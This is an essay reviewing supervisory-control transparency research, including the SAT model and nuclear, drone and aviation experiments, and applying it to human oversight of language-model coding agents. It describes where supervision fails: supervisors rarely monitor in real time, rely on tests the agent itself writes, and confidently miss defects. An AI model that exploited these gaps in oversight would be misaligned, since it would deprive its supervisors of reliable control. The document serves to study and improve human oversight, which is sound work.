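# Applying supervisory-control transparency models to language-model software agents

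## What are supervisory control and agent transparency?

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. Airline pilots work this way while the autopilot is flying, as do power-station operators and people who direct several drones from one screen. Engineers and psychologists have studied such work since the 1960s, and much of their effort has gone into working out what the machine should show its supervisor. They use the term "transparency" for making a machine's state, reasons and expectations visible to that person. What to show the supervisor is now also a question for software agents, which are language models that work through a task by repeatedly choosing and using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line.

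### The supervisor's five functions

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with the workplace. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared the operator of an automated system to a manager who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and then summarize the results. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to get involved. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff, between the person and the process.

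In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes a control loop by taking readings from the world, acting, and adjusting its actions to new readings, with only general authorisation from the supervisor. In the broader sense, the computer need only process raw data into a display or expand a short command into many small actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback. The two can look the same to the supervisor because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer.

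Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop, including setting subgoals. Teaching (called "instructing" in the 1984 volume) means putting that plan into a form the computer can execute. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments while it continues. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop, either to switch tasks or to take emergency action by hand. Learning means using experience to improve the next plan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers that starts from Sheridan's scheme, adds that planning begins with understanding what the system can do.

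These functions form loops that run at different speeds. The loop between watching and adjusting is quick. After an intervention, the supervisor usually returns to teaching because the computer needs new instructions, and this loop takes longer. The slowest loop runs from learning back to planning.

Systems differ in how much they leave to the person. The simplest case in Sheridan and Hennessy's volume is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. In a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards when something goes badly wrong, but the operators must take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures entirely themselves.

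No supervisor can keep track of everything that happens in a complex, partly autonomous system. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that the ideal system would provide exactly the information needed for a particular decision, raise an alert when something required attention, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out the likely results of each.

### Situation awareness and the SAT model

Which information a decision needs depends on what it means for a person to be informed. Most researchers in the field use the account of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. The 1988 definition, on which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) relies, has three steps, each building on the one before: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, a control-room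 operator perceives that the water level in a tank is falling, understands that a valve must be leaking, and anticipates that a pump will run dry within ten minutes. The idea has held up reasonably well. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley found 47 studies, many of them military, in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) uses Endsley's scheme, which describes a person's awareness of a situation, to describe what should be on the screen. The work came from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, and concerned robots, drones and the planning programs that direct them. Its situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model sorts what an agent should show into three levels.

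Level 1 covers the agent's current state and plan: its goal, progress, condition and proposed actions. For a drone, that means position, speed, altitude, remaining fuel and intended route. One prototype display showed a proposed route as a dashed line on a map, and the line became solid once the operator confirmed the plan.

Level 2 is the agent's reasoning, including the constraints (such as no-fly zones and fuel limits), opportunities, risks and trade-offs that shaped its plan. Chen and colleagues reproduce a design in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive and more opaque the better its equipment suits the mission. The operator can then see when the planner passed over the nearest vehicle because it lacks the right equipment. Seeing the reasoning also lets the supervisor correct it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*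 (2018) gives an example in which a planner shows that it considered three constraints, and an operator tells it to ignore one because of intelligence the planner never received. If the planner had shown only its route, the operator might not have realised that an unnecessary constraint had affected it.

Level 3 covers the agent's projected outcomes and their uncertainty, including what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how far to rely on those predictions. This is the hardest level to display well. People misjudge probabilities near zero and one, and the scale can mislead them further. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it increases the odds about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues found the research on displaying uncertainty "anything but clear", but they suggested using ranges instead of single figures, and graphics instead of numbers.

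The levels mirror Endsley's three steps but do not build on one another in the same way. A person who is short of time may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and its projected result (Level 3), without the reasoning (Level 2). The 2018 paper therefore calls the levels independent. It also extends the model so that information flows both ways, with the agent keeping track of the person's goals and reasoning.

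Uncertainty does not fit neatly at Level 3, because an agent can be unsure about the present as well as the future. The designers of a display for a robotic mule, which carries supplies for an infantry squad, drew auras around some icons to mark uncertain information. Those icons showed what the robot had detected in its surroundings, which is Level 1 information. Experimenters later treated uncertainty as a separate fourth step that they could add to a display or leave out. Past performance is also hard to place, since Chen and colleagues list it under both Level 2 and Level 3.

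Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) criticize this looseness in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a study for the US nuclear industry. They found that designers had put the same kind of content at different levels, even within the laboratory that produced the model. Participants in two studies of a Level 3 display may therefore have seen rather different things. It is safer to use the model as a checklist of what a supervisor might want to know than as a scale on which a higher number means more transparency.

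### Trust that matches ability

Chen and colleagues argue that showing people more about an agent should produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the agent is right, rather than simply more trust. They classify outcomes by whether the agent is right and how the person responds. Accepting a correct plan is proper use. Overriding a correct plan is disuse, caused by distrust. Accepting a wrong plan is misuse, caused by overtrust. Overriding a wrong plan and correcting it is "proper disuse". Calibrated trust alone does not prevent a fifth outcome, in which the person rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one.

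A transparent display should therefore make people accept the agent's output more often when it is right and reject it more often when it is wrong. If the agent is unreliable, a good display should make people trust the agent less.

Sheridan and Hennessy had already argued that greater transparency need not bring greater trust. They added that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its true quality, and that those who wrongly distrust it may spend much of their time checking its low-level functions. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy's volume cites a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

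Transparency also gives the operator more to read. Chen and colleagues expected this to raise workload, the mental effort a task demands, though they thought a Level 3 display might offset some of the increase by doing calculations that the operator would otherwise have to do. Experiments have given mixed results on whether displays built on the model produce calibrated trust without raising workload too much.

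### Seeing into a machine and seeing through it

"Transparent" also has an older sense that means nearly the opposite. Spectacles are transparent in this sense because the wearer looks through them without noticing them. Computer scientists likewise call a process transparent to the user when the user never notices it. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart call this transparency-in-use and contrast it with reflective transparency, which lets a person look into a system and think about how it works. A device can have either without the other. For example, a broken clock in a glass case may be easy to understand, but anyone using it will notice that it is broken.

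Skraaning and colleagues use the plainer terms "seeing-into" and "seeing-through", and they use the Boeing 737 MAX to show why the choice between them matters. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to pitch the nose up too steeply. To counter this, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS worked silently, and Boeing left it out of the flight crew's manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, faulty sensors set off MCAS, and the pilots had to fight a system they could neither see nor understand.

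Skraaning and colleagues draw a narrower lesson than "show everything". Electronic stability control in cars also intervenes without telling the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. A display that showed the workings of every such system would overwhelm the operator. Boeing's error was to treat MCAS as fail-safe, a system that would never need a person's help, when its design left it vulnerable to a faulty sensor. Hiding a system's workings is reasonable only if nobody has to step in, but supervisory control assumes that someone will have to.

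Research on supervisors, including work on the SAT model, uses "transparency" to mean that users can see into a system. The wording can still confuse readers, because Sheridan and Hennessy wrote in 1984 that transparency lets users "see through" to the workings of the system, by which they meant seeing into it.

### Software agents

A software agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A person types a task, and the model receives it along with a description of the available tools. The model then requests an action, such as opening a page, running a command or changing lines in a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message instead of a request, or until something or someone stops it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work this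 way. Park and colleagues write that, given a task description, these agents can plan their own approach, explore a codebase, run commands and make changes across many files.

Such a run can produce three kinds of record. The action log is a list of the agent's tool calls, written by the surrounding software rather than the model. The trace is what the interface shows a person of the agent's steps, reasoning and summaries. It may be full or sparse, and a designer can collapse fifty tool calls into a single line. The self-report is the message in which the agent tells the user what it did, and the model generates it like any other text.

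### A patrol and a customer database

Two small cases show what the levels look like in practice. The situations and all the figures in them are invented.

A port has four drones and one operator. At dusk the operator asks the planning software for a patrol of the eastern fence, and the software proposes sending drone 3 on a route that goes well around the oil terminal. At Level 1 the screen shows drone 3's location, its battery level of 90 per cent, its task of patrolling the eastern fence, and the proposed route as a dashed line on the map. The operator can then notice if the software has picked the wrong fence.

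Level 2 adds the agent's reasons. Drone 1 is closer but has no thermal camera, and according to the agent, the lights along the fence are out. The detour avoids a no-fly zone over the terminal. An operator who knows that electricians repaired the lights an hour ago can now see that the nearer drone would be adequate.

At Level 3 the software predicts that the patrol will take 35 minutes and that the drone will land with 25 to 35 per cent of its battery left. It estimates about a nine-in-ten chance of covering the whole fence. The main uncertainty is the wind, because the latest weather report is three hours old. The screen marks that report in yellow, and the operator may decide to wait for a new one.

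In the other case, a shop owner asks a software agent to remove duplicates from a customer database of 12,400 records. The agent compares the records and finds 380 suspected duplicates. Before deleting anything, it issues an approval request, a pause in which an agent asks a person to allow or refuse an action.

Level 1 here covers the state of the job and the next step. The agent has compared all 12,400 records and marked 380 as duplicates, which it will now delete. If the owner only wanted the duplicates taken off a mailing list, they can say so before the deletion.

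The Level 2 reasoning is the agent's rule for deciding that two records belong to one customer. The agent treats them as the same customer if the email addresses match, or if both the surname and the postal address match, and it plans to keep the record with the most recent order. An owner who sells to many families will notice that this rule would merge the records of a mother and daughter who share a surname and live in the same house.

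For Level 3, the agent would have to say what the deletion will lead to. The database will shrink to 12,020 records, and past orders that belong to a deleted record will move to the one that remains. About 20 of the 380 are probably different people, and they can be recovered only by restoring last night's backup, which would also erase today's orders. The owner could approve the other 360 and check the doubtful ones by hand.

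Suppose the owner approves everything. The action log records the delete command and the number of rows it removed. The trace may contain only the line "Cleaning up customer records". In its self-report, the agent then states that it has removed 380 duplicates.

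## Did transparency help people who supervise drones, robots and power plants?

The SAT model implies that a supervisor who sees all three levels will understand the situation better and judge the agent's advice more accurately. Researchers have been testing this since about 2014, mostly in simulators. They have found much stronger evidence that transparency helps when a person judges one proposal at a time than when the person oversees a machine that carries out a long job by itself.

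*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experimental studies, selected from 1,714 search results, that compared more and less transparent displays in safety-critical work. About half were military, and eight used the SAT model to design their displays. The review groups the studies by what the participants had to do, because the task determines what a person needs to know. In six studies, participants responded to an agent's proposals, for example by choosing between two plans for a drone. In five, they supervised the machine, correcting it or taking over when necessary. In the other six, they only watched.

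The table shows what more transparency did in each group, according to van de Merwe and colleagues.

| What participants did | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered proposals | 6 | Only one study measured it, with conflicting results | No change | Mostly better choices; response times went both ways |
| Watched and intervened | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower; higher in one study | Mostly better; worse in one experiment |
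| Only watched | 6 | Mostly unchanged; some gains | Mostly unchanged | Hardly measured |

The data on situation awareness are limited because only nine of the 17 studies measured it, and they used different methods. Some experimenters paused the simulation and quizzed participants about what was happening. Others asked participants to rate their own awareness, which may measure confidence more than knowledge. In one study of mission planning for a helicopter that flies with drones, the experimenters used both methods and found that transparency improved quiz scores but not self-ratings.

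### Judging an agent's proposals

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants direct uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles through 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. In each mission an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Plan A was better in five missions out of eight. In the other three, outside information such as a commander's wishes or a new intelligence message made Plan B better. The first display showed only the basic plan (Level 1). The second added the agent's reasoning about speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities (Level 2), and the third also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed (Level 3). *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants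 accepted correct plans 76 per cent of the time with the first display, 87 per cent with the second and 89 per cent with the third. They rejected wrong plans 55, 67 and 81 per cent of the time.

Accepting every recommendation would have been correct in 63 per cent of missions. Based on the rates above, participants chose correctly in about 68 per cent of missions with the plain display, 80 per cent with the reasoning and 86 per cent with all three levels. Showing the reasoning was enough to get people to accept good plans, since the further two-point gain with all three levels was not statistically reliable. Showing the agent's uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting bad plans. Participants took no longer to decide and did not find the work harder. They also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display. The agent was equally reliable throughout, so more trust would not by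 itself be a benefit, but participants also became better at telling its good plans from its bad ones.

The rejection rates rest on few decisions, because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display. Participants also never had to deal with a faulty explanation, because, as Bhaskara notes, the information supporting the agent's recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

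*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that transparency helped. In its experiment, 131 undergraduates chose between two vehicles in 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. The plainer display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one added bar graphs of how the program had scored each vehicle, including the effect of conditions such as rain along the route. When the program overlooked a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. A tenth of the correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so that students could not simply reject any advice with a mistake in it.

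With the fuller display, the students accepted good advice more often, decided faster and found the work easier, but they were no better at rejecting bad advice. Their judgement improved overall, though they also became more inclined to agree with the program, right or wrong. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found the same bias, and in one from 2021 a more transparent display made people worse at rejecting bad advice. The researchers suspect that people do not always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice against it. The students had at most 25 seconds per mission, which may partly explain why they were worse at rejecting bad advice than Mercado's participants.

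Extra information can also cancel the benefit of information already on the screen. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. When the agent gave a reason for its suggestion, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer bad suggestions than when it only recommended the change. When it also gave the age of the fog report, most of the improvement disappeared, and wrong acceptances were no longer reliably lower than with no explanation. Wright and colleagues thought the age of the report had made the message ambiguous. Someone who reads that a fog report is an hour old, for example, has to work out whether the fog is still there, and the agent's message didn't help with that.

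Most of the remaining studies of proposals found similar results. Van de Merwe and colleagues found three studies in which transparency improved both the acceptance of good proposals and the rejection of bad ones, and none in which it made these decisions less accurate. They seem to count the 2021 experiment among the three, although *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people in it became worse at rejecting bad advice. In another study, airline pilots acting as ground staff had to find alternative landing sites for aircraft, and they checked the planner's recommendations less when its display was more transparent. The display may have already given them the information they needed, or it may have made them less wary. When a software agent requests approval, a person also has to decide about a single action, but usually has no rival plan to compare it with.

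### Watching without intervening

People who only watch an agent gain less from transparency, or at least experimenters have measured smaller gains. In one series of studies, participants looked out for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring the display of an infantry squad's robotic mule. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* compares four versions of that display. When the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its current state and main motive, participants understood its reasoning better and predicted more accurately what would happen to it next. The gains were small, with the choice of display accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Participants knew the robot's current state equally well with every version, and marking uncertain information brought no further improvement.

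The review includes two other experiments on the same robot. In one, eye tracking showed that participants looked longer at the fuller displays, a sign of extra mental work. In the other, transparency made no difference to how well people spotted threats around them. Giving people more information as they watched self-driving cars did not improve their understanding of the situation. However, an automated wingman lowered a pilot's workload when it announced that it intended to support the pilot and correct mistakes, perhaps because people relax a little when they know a teammate is covering for them.

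The clearest positive result comes from a 2024 study of professionals, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ships' navigators on an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators interpreted the system's display in 16 traffic situations, half of them more complex than the rest. The four versions of the display differed in how much they revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. With more transparent displays, the navigators understood the situation better and reported no more workload. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but transparency cancelled that effect. However, the navigators took longer to grasp the system's decision and planned action when the display included its reasoning. That delay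 may matter when a ship must turn at once, and the researchers warn developers about time-critical uses.

### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

The five studies in which people had to intervene come closest to supervisory control as Sheridan described it. Most of them favour transparency. In two studies of drone control, operators understood the situation better and found the work easier when they saw how a drone was changing its flight path, or received a message about what it could still do, such as that it could follow its route but needed help with altitude and speed. Participants reported more workload only in the study of a simple robot on a track that explained its turns in text, apparently because they had more to read.

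*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) is the most informative of the five. It reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a simulator of an entire nuclear power plant.

Two of the experiments concerned automation that controls single components of the plant. It includes interlocks that block unsafe actions, controllers that hold a quantity such as a water level steady, protections that act when a value goes out of range, and programs that run short sequences. Conventional displays hide much of this activity, so an operator may see a valve move without knowing what moved it. Skraaning and Jamieson showed the activity next to the component on the screen, added detailed displays for controllers and programs, and had the system report its actions in words.

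With these displays, the crews responded faster to both minor and major upsets, noticed more process deviations such as alarms, and did better at reaching goals such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated the work as less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when the spoken reports included both which piece of equipment had failed and why. The evidence for that gain is weaker than the evidence for the gains in speed and detection, because it rests on the operators' ratings of their own awareness.

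In the third experiment, the automation carried out all the procedures for starting the plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and stepped in if something interrupted it. In one condition, the crew had to infer what the automation was doing from the plant's readings. In the other, two additional displays showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, upcoming actions, and a history of what the automation had done.

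Crews with the additional displays understood the state of the plant no better, had no lower workload and were no more likely to complete the start-up than crews without them. They also detected fewer process deviations and carried out fewer checks. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency helps with automation of single components, and that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to agents.

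Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that monitoring both the plant and the automation running it may have been more than the crew could manage, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention from the plant to the automation. This fits the results, since an operator reading a list of completed steps is not looking at the reactor's pressure. But the experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because it differed from the other two in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared. The same information might have helped if it had been part of the displays the crew already used for the plant.

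Of the three experiments, the plant start-up is most like supervising a software agent. When automation handles a single component, operators are still doing the job themselves, and a mark beside a valve gives them one piece of information when they need it. In the start-up, the automation worked through a long sequence and the crew intervened only when necessary. The transparent display was a running list of past, present and future steps, separate from what those steps were changing. Someone supervising a coding agent is in much the same position. The trace appears in one window while the agent changes files that are open elsewhere or not open at all. The supervisor has to follow both, and reading the trace takes time away from looking at the code.

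Supervising a software agent is harder than supervising the plant in one way and easier in another. The plant's automation followed set procedures, so a trained crew could know which step should come next. A software agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its supervisor has no such standard to check them against. However, a reactor keeps running while the crew reads a display, whereas a person can often let a software agent finish and examine the files afterwards. The loss of vigilance seen in the control room may therefore matter less when an agent writes a program that a developer will test before anyone uses it than when it sends emails or deletes records.

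A more recent experiment also found that a fuller display can hinder operators. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report of November 2025 by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a test of 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators had to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target and balance the fuel in two tanks, all at once. An automated assistant estimated their workload from a model of the tasks and took over one task when the load became too high. The display showed the assistant's state and reasons in half of the sessions and much less in the other half. The researchers also varied whether the assistant took over by itself or left the decision to the pilot.

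Vogl and colleagues had expected the transparent display to reduce workload and improve situation awareness, but workload rose (η² = 0.35, a large effect by the usual standards), and the pilots understood and anticipated events better with the sparser display. Transparency did not reliably increase trust either, but letting the pilot decide when to hand over a task did. A sparse display combined with voluntary handover gave the best results overall, and the researchers recommend it as the default, with more detail available on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

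The experiment used a simple simulation, and the aviators were busy with their own tasks, so any additional panel competed with those tasks for their attention. The results are therefore weak evidence about supervisors who have nothing else to do, and more relevant to people who do their own work while an agent does something else for them.

### Is there an average gain?

Reviews that examine these studies individually are mostly favourable. Van de Merwe and colleagues found an overall trend towards a benefit, with promising effects both for people who answer proposals and for supervisors. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) make a stronger claim in *Humans and Autonomy*, a review from the US Army laboratory that devised the SAT model. They write that the experiments "verified the main tenets of the SAT model", citing Mercado's experiment and a follow-up in which uncertainty information again helped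 people most in rejecting wrong plans.

Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reached a less positive conclusion. Dissatisfied with reviews that describe studies in words, Rajabiyazdi pooled the results of ten studies statistically. The analysis did not show that transparency improves task performance on average in studies of this kind.

A narrative review and a meta-analysis can disagree because they weigh evidence differently. A narrative review looks mainly at whether each study found an improvement, a decline or no effect, so a small, noisy study counts about as much as a large, precise one, and a tiny gain about as much as a big one. A meta-analysis estimates the size of the effect in each study, weights it by its precision, and tests whether the average is clearly above zero. Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted a more rigorous quantitative comparison, but some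 of the studies they reviewed reported full statistics and others almost none.

Transparency could have real effects even though Rajabiyazdi's average is uncertain, because the ten studies used different displays and tasks and may include both gains and losses. In the experiments above, transparency helped people choose between plans and helped crews who were operating single components, but it hindered crews who were monitoring a fully automated start-up. An average over such cases is of little use to a designer who needs to know whether a particular display helps with a particular task. Still, the meta-analysis rules out the common assumption that a display which shows more is better until someone proves otherwise.

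In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues similarly concluded that it was premature to accept the SAT model itself as validated. Task performance rose from one transparency level to the next in some experiments, as the model predicted, but not in others. The effects on workload were weak or confined to parts of a questionnaire, and the gains in situation awareness were small. Their judgement and Rajabiyazdi's are not wholly independent, since Rajabiyazdi belonged to the research group that Skraaning and Jamieson led. The most favourable assessments are not wholly independent either, since several come from the laboratory that designed the model and ran many of the tests.

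### The levels have no separate results

All 17 studies in van de Merwe's review compared displays with others that showed the same information and more. In the experiments based on the SAT model, participants typically saw Level 1 (the plan) alone, then Levels 1 and 2 (the plan and its reasoning), then all three levels, which added projections. This design can measure what reasoning adds to a plan and what projections add to a plan with reasoning, but not what projections would do without the reasoning.

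The gap matters because Chen and colleagues themselves suggested that a person in a hurry could do without the reasoning. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this, and none of the cumulative designs in the later review could test it. If the plan is always on the screen, the test needs only four displays: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, the plan with projections, and the plan with both. The usual experiment leaves out the plan with projections but no reasons.

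In Mercado's experiment, the rate of correct rejections rose by 14 points when the display added the agent's uncertainty to its reasoning. Showing the uncertainty alone might have had the same effect. If so, designers could leave out the reasoning, particularly on a small screen. But the uncertainty may be useful only alongside the reasoning. For example, a remark about fog may help only someone who already knows that the agent chose the vehicle for its speed.

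A cumulative design also confounds the kind of information with the amount, because every added level gives the operator more to read. When the fullest display does no better than the one before it, as with the robotic mule, the last item may be useless, or it may be useful but overlooked among the rest. In the convoy experiment, the harmful addition was one short line about the time of a report, which suggests that the content caused the harm rather than the amount. Most of the other studies have no similar evidence for separating the two.

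### Few of the participants were experts

In 12 of the 17 studies, the participants had no expertise in the work they were simulating. Most were university students or local residents who took part for course credit or money. Four studies used people whom van de Merwe and colleagues count as experts, and one did not describe its participants. Two of the four expert groups were ordinary car drivers watching automated cars. The other two, nuclear crews and airline pilots, were the only professional operators in the review. The number of participants per study ranged from 10 to 176.

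Participants' lack of expertise could bias the results in either direction. A student who knows nothing about drones may benefit from an explanation that would be obvious to an experienced operator. But an expert can notice that a reason is wrong, which a student may be unable to do however clearly the display presents it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites four realistic studies that used experts and reports that they have generally supported transparency. One of them is by Skraaning and Jamieson, whose start-up experiment found the opposite. The Army's results with its aviators came later. Professionals have produced some of the best results for transparency and some of the worst. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to their expertise, because the professionals who did worse with transparency also had a process to watch or control, while the students chose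 between plans.

The students in the plan-choice experiments were novices, but they had prepared for the task. Those in the 2024 experiment watched a 20-minute presentation and completed 20 practice missions without advice before they worked with the program. They knew the program could be wrong, and after every mission they found out whether it had been.

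## Who supervises software agents, and what does the work involve?

People who supervise software agents usually start without even the short preparation given to students in the plan-choice experiments. Most of what researchers know about these supervisors comes from professional programmers, who adopted agents early and can read what an agent produces, but the work is spreading to people who can't. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis that found about 17 per cent of ChatGPT use at work was for tasks outside the user's own occupation.

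### Sheridan's five functions become seven stages

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers each work for about 40 minutes on their own projects with their usual coding agents. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise the agents. The researchers used the diagrams and recordings to revise Sheridan's scheme of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning into seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

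In the Plan stage, the developer writes down the goal, the limits and the criteria for success. A language model can take the plan in ordinary language, so writing the plan is also the first round of teaching. Developers often revise a plan several times before the agent starts, and some ask a second model to criticise it.

While the agent runs, the developer can Monitor it by reading its reasoning, its commands and its changes to files. The developer can also Wait, which has no counterpart in Sheridan's scheme. Some participants planned the next task or turned to another agent while they waited, and one watched YouTube. They insisted that waiting was different from monitoring, although many switched between the two within a single run.

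Review is the other new stage. Sheridan treated judging the results as part of monitoring, but a coding agent hands over finished work, and developers assess it separately. They read the changed lines, run tests and try out the new feature. One participant looked for differences between what they had intended and what the agent produced, because the agent guesses at whatever the plan left out.

A developer who finds a problem can intervene in two ways. In Teach, which now means only correction, the developer writes another prompt and the agent resumes work. In Manual Fix, the developer changes the code by hand, usually because that is quicker than explaining the change.

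Update Assets replaces learning, and developers often skip it. Besides remembering a lesson, a developer can write it into a file that the agent reads at the start of later tasks. One programmer on Reddit keeps a file of the agent's mistakes and has a standing rule that the agent must add to it.

Park and colleagues showed the participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the diagrams resemble it more closely. The evidence is therefore stronger for the stages that differ from the scheme than for those that match it. The researchers then looked for all seven stages in developers' discussions on Reddit. In a sample of 30 threads, they marked 366 passages about Review and 73 about Monitor. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

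### Most oversight happens before and after the run

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) reported similar findings using a different method. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They sorted the developers' accounts into four forms of oversight.

A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others left every setting at its default. Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent and splitting the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in, and post hoc review means checking and correcting the result.

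The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent mid-run worked poorly, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Most of the discussion was about review. How thoroughly developers reviewed an agent's work depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

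Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Agents now get much longer tasks, and some developers in Park's Reddit threads leave them running for days. More can go wrong in a run that long, but nobody watches the whole time, so the developers put more work into the plan and then wait. A display that helps a control-room operator follow events as they happen may not help someone much if they return after the work is done.

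### Four shortcuts

Reviewing an agent's code is slow because the developer did not write it, and each correction may change other parts of the code, which then need another look. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers use to cope:

- They read the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the output, the agent's reasons or its summary for anything odd.
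- They trust the agent where they lack the knowledge to check it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and nobody could read everything a busy agent produces. But each shortcut fails under particular conditions. Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, and the agent often writes the tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) adds that tests may not suit the user's expertise.

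In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what can go wrong when people rely on tests. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent and had to get the code through a set of automatic checks. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that its code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the requirements in the other two. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

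Developers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A third of the tasks contained such a defect, so the experiment can't show how often users miss defects in real agents' code, but it does show that a developer's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the code is right.

### One person in two roles

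The user of a software agent sets the task, wants the result, and is also supposed to guard against harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) centres on this double role. A reactor crew, by contrast, does not decide how much electricity the country needs, and checking the plant is a large part of its job. For the user of an agent, checking uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

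The difference is one of degree. Pilots also want to land on time, and the developer who approved every line had colleagues who would ask what the code did. But a pilot's employer pays for vigilance and trains people in it, while an agent's user is usually not paid for it.

Operators also hand over to a colleague when they leave. When an agent's user goes to lunch, often nobody takes over, and the user has to work out what happened after coming back.

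Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, name four things a supervisor needs: knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. They argue that companies mostly provide the last, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. A pause button doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents that refer decisions to a person who lacks the context, time or expertise to make them.

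### What do supervisors learn about the system and the task?

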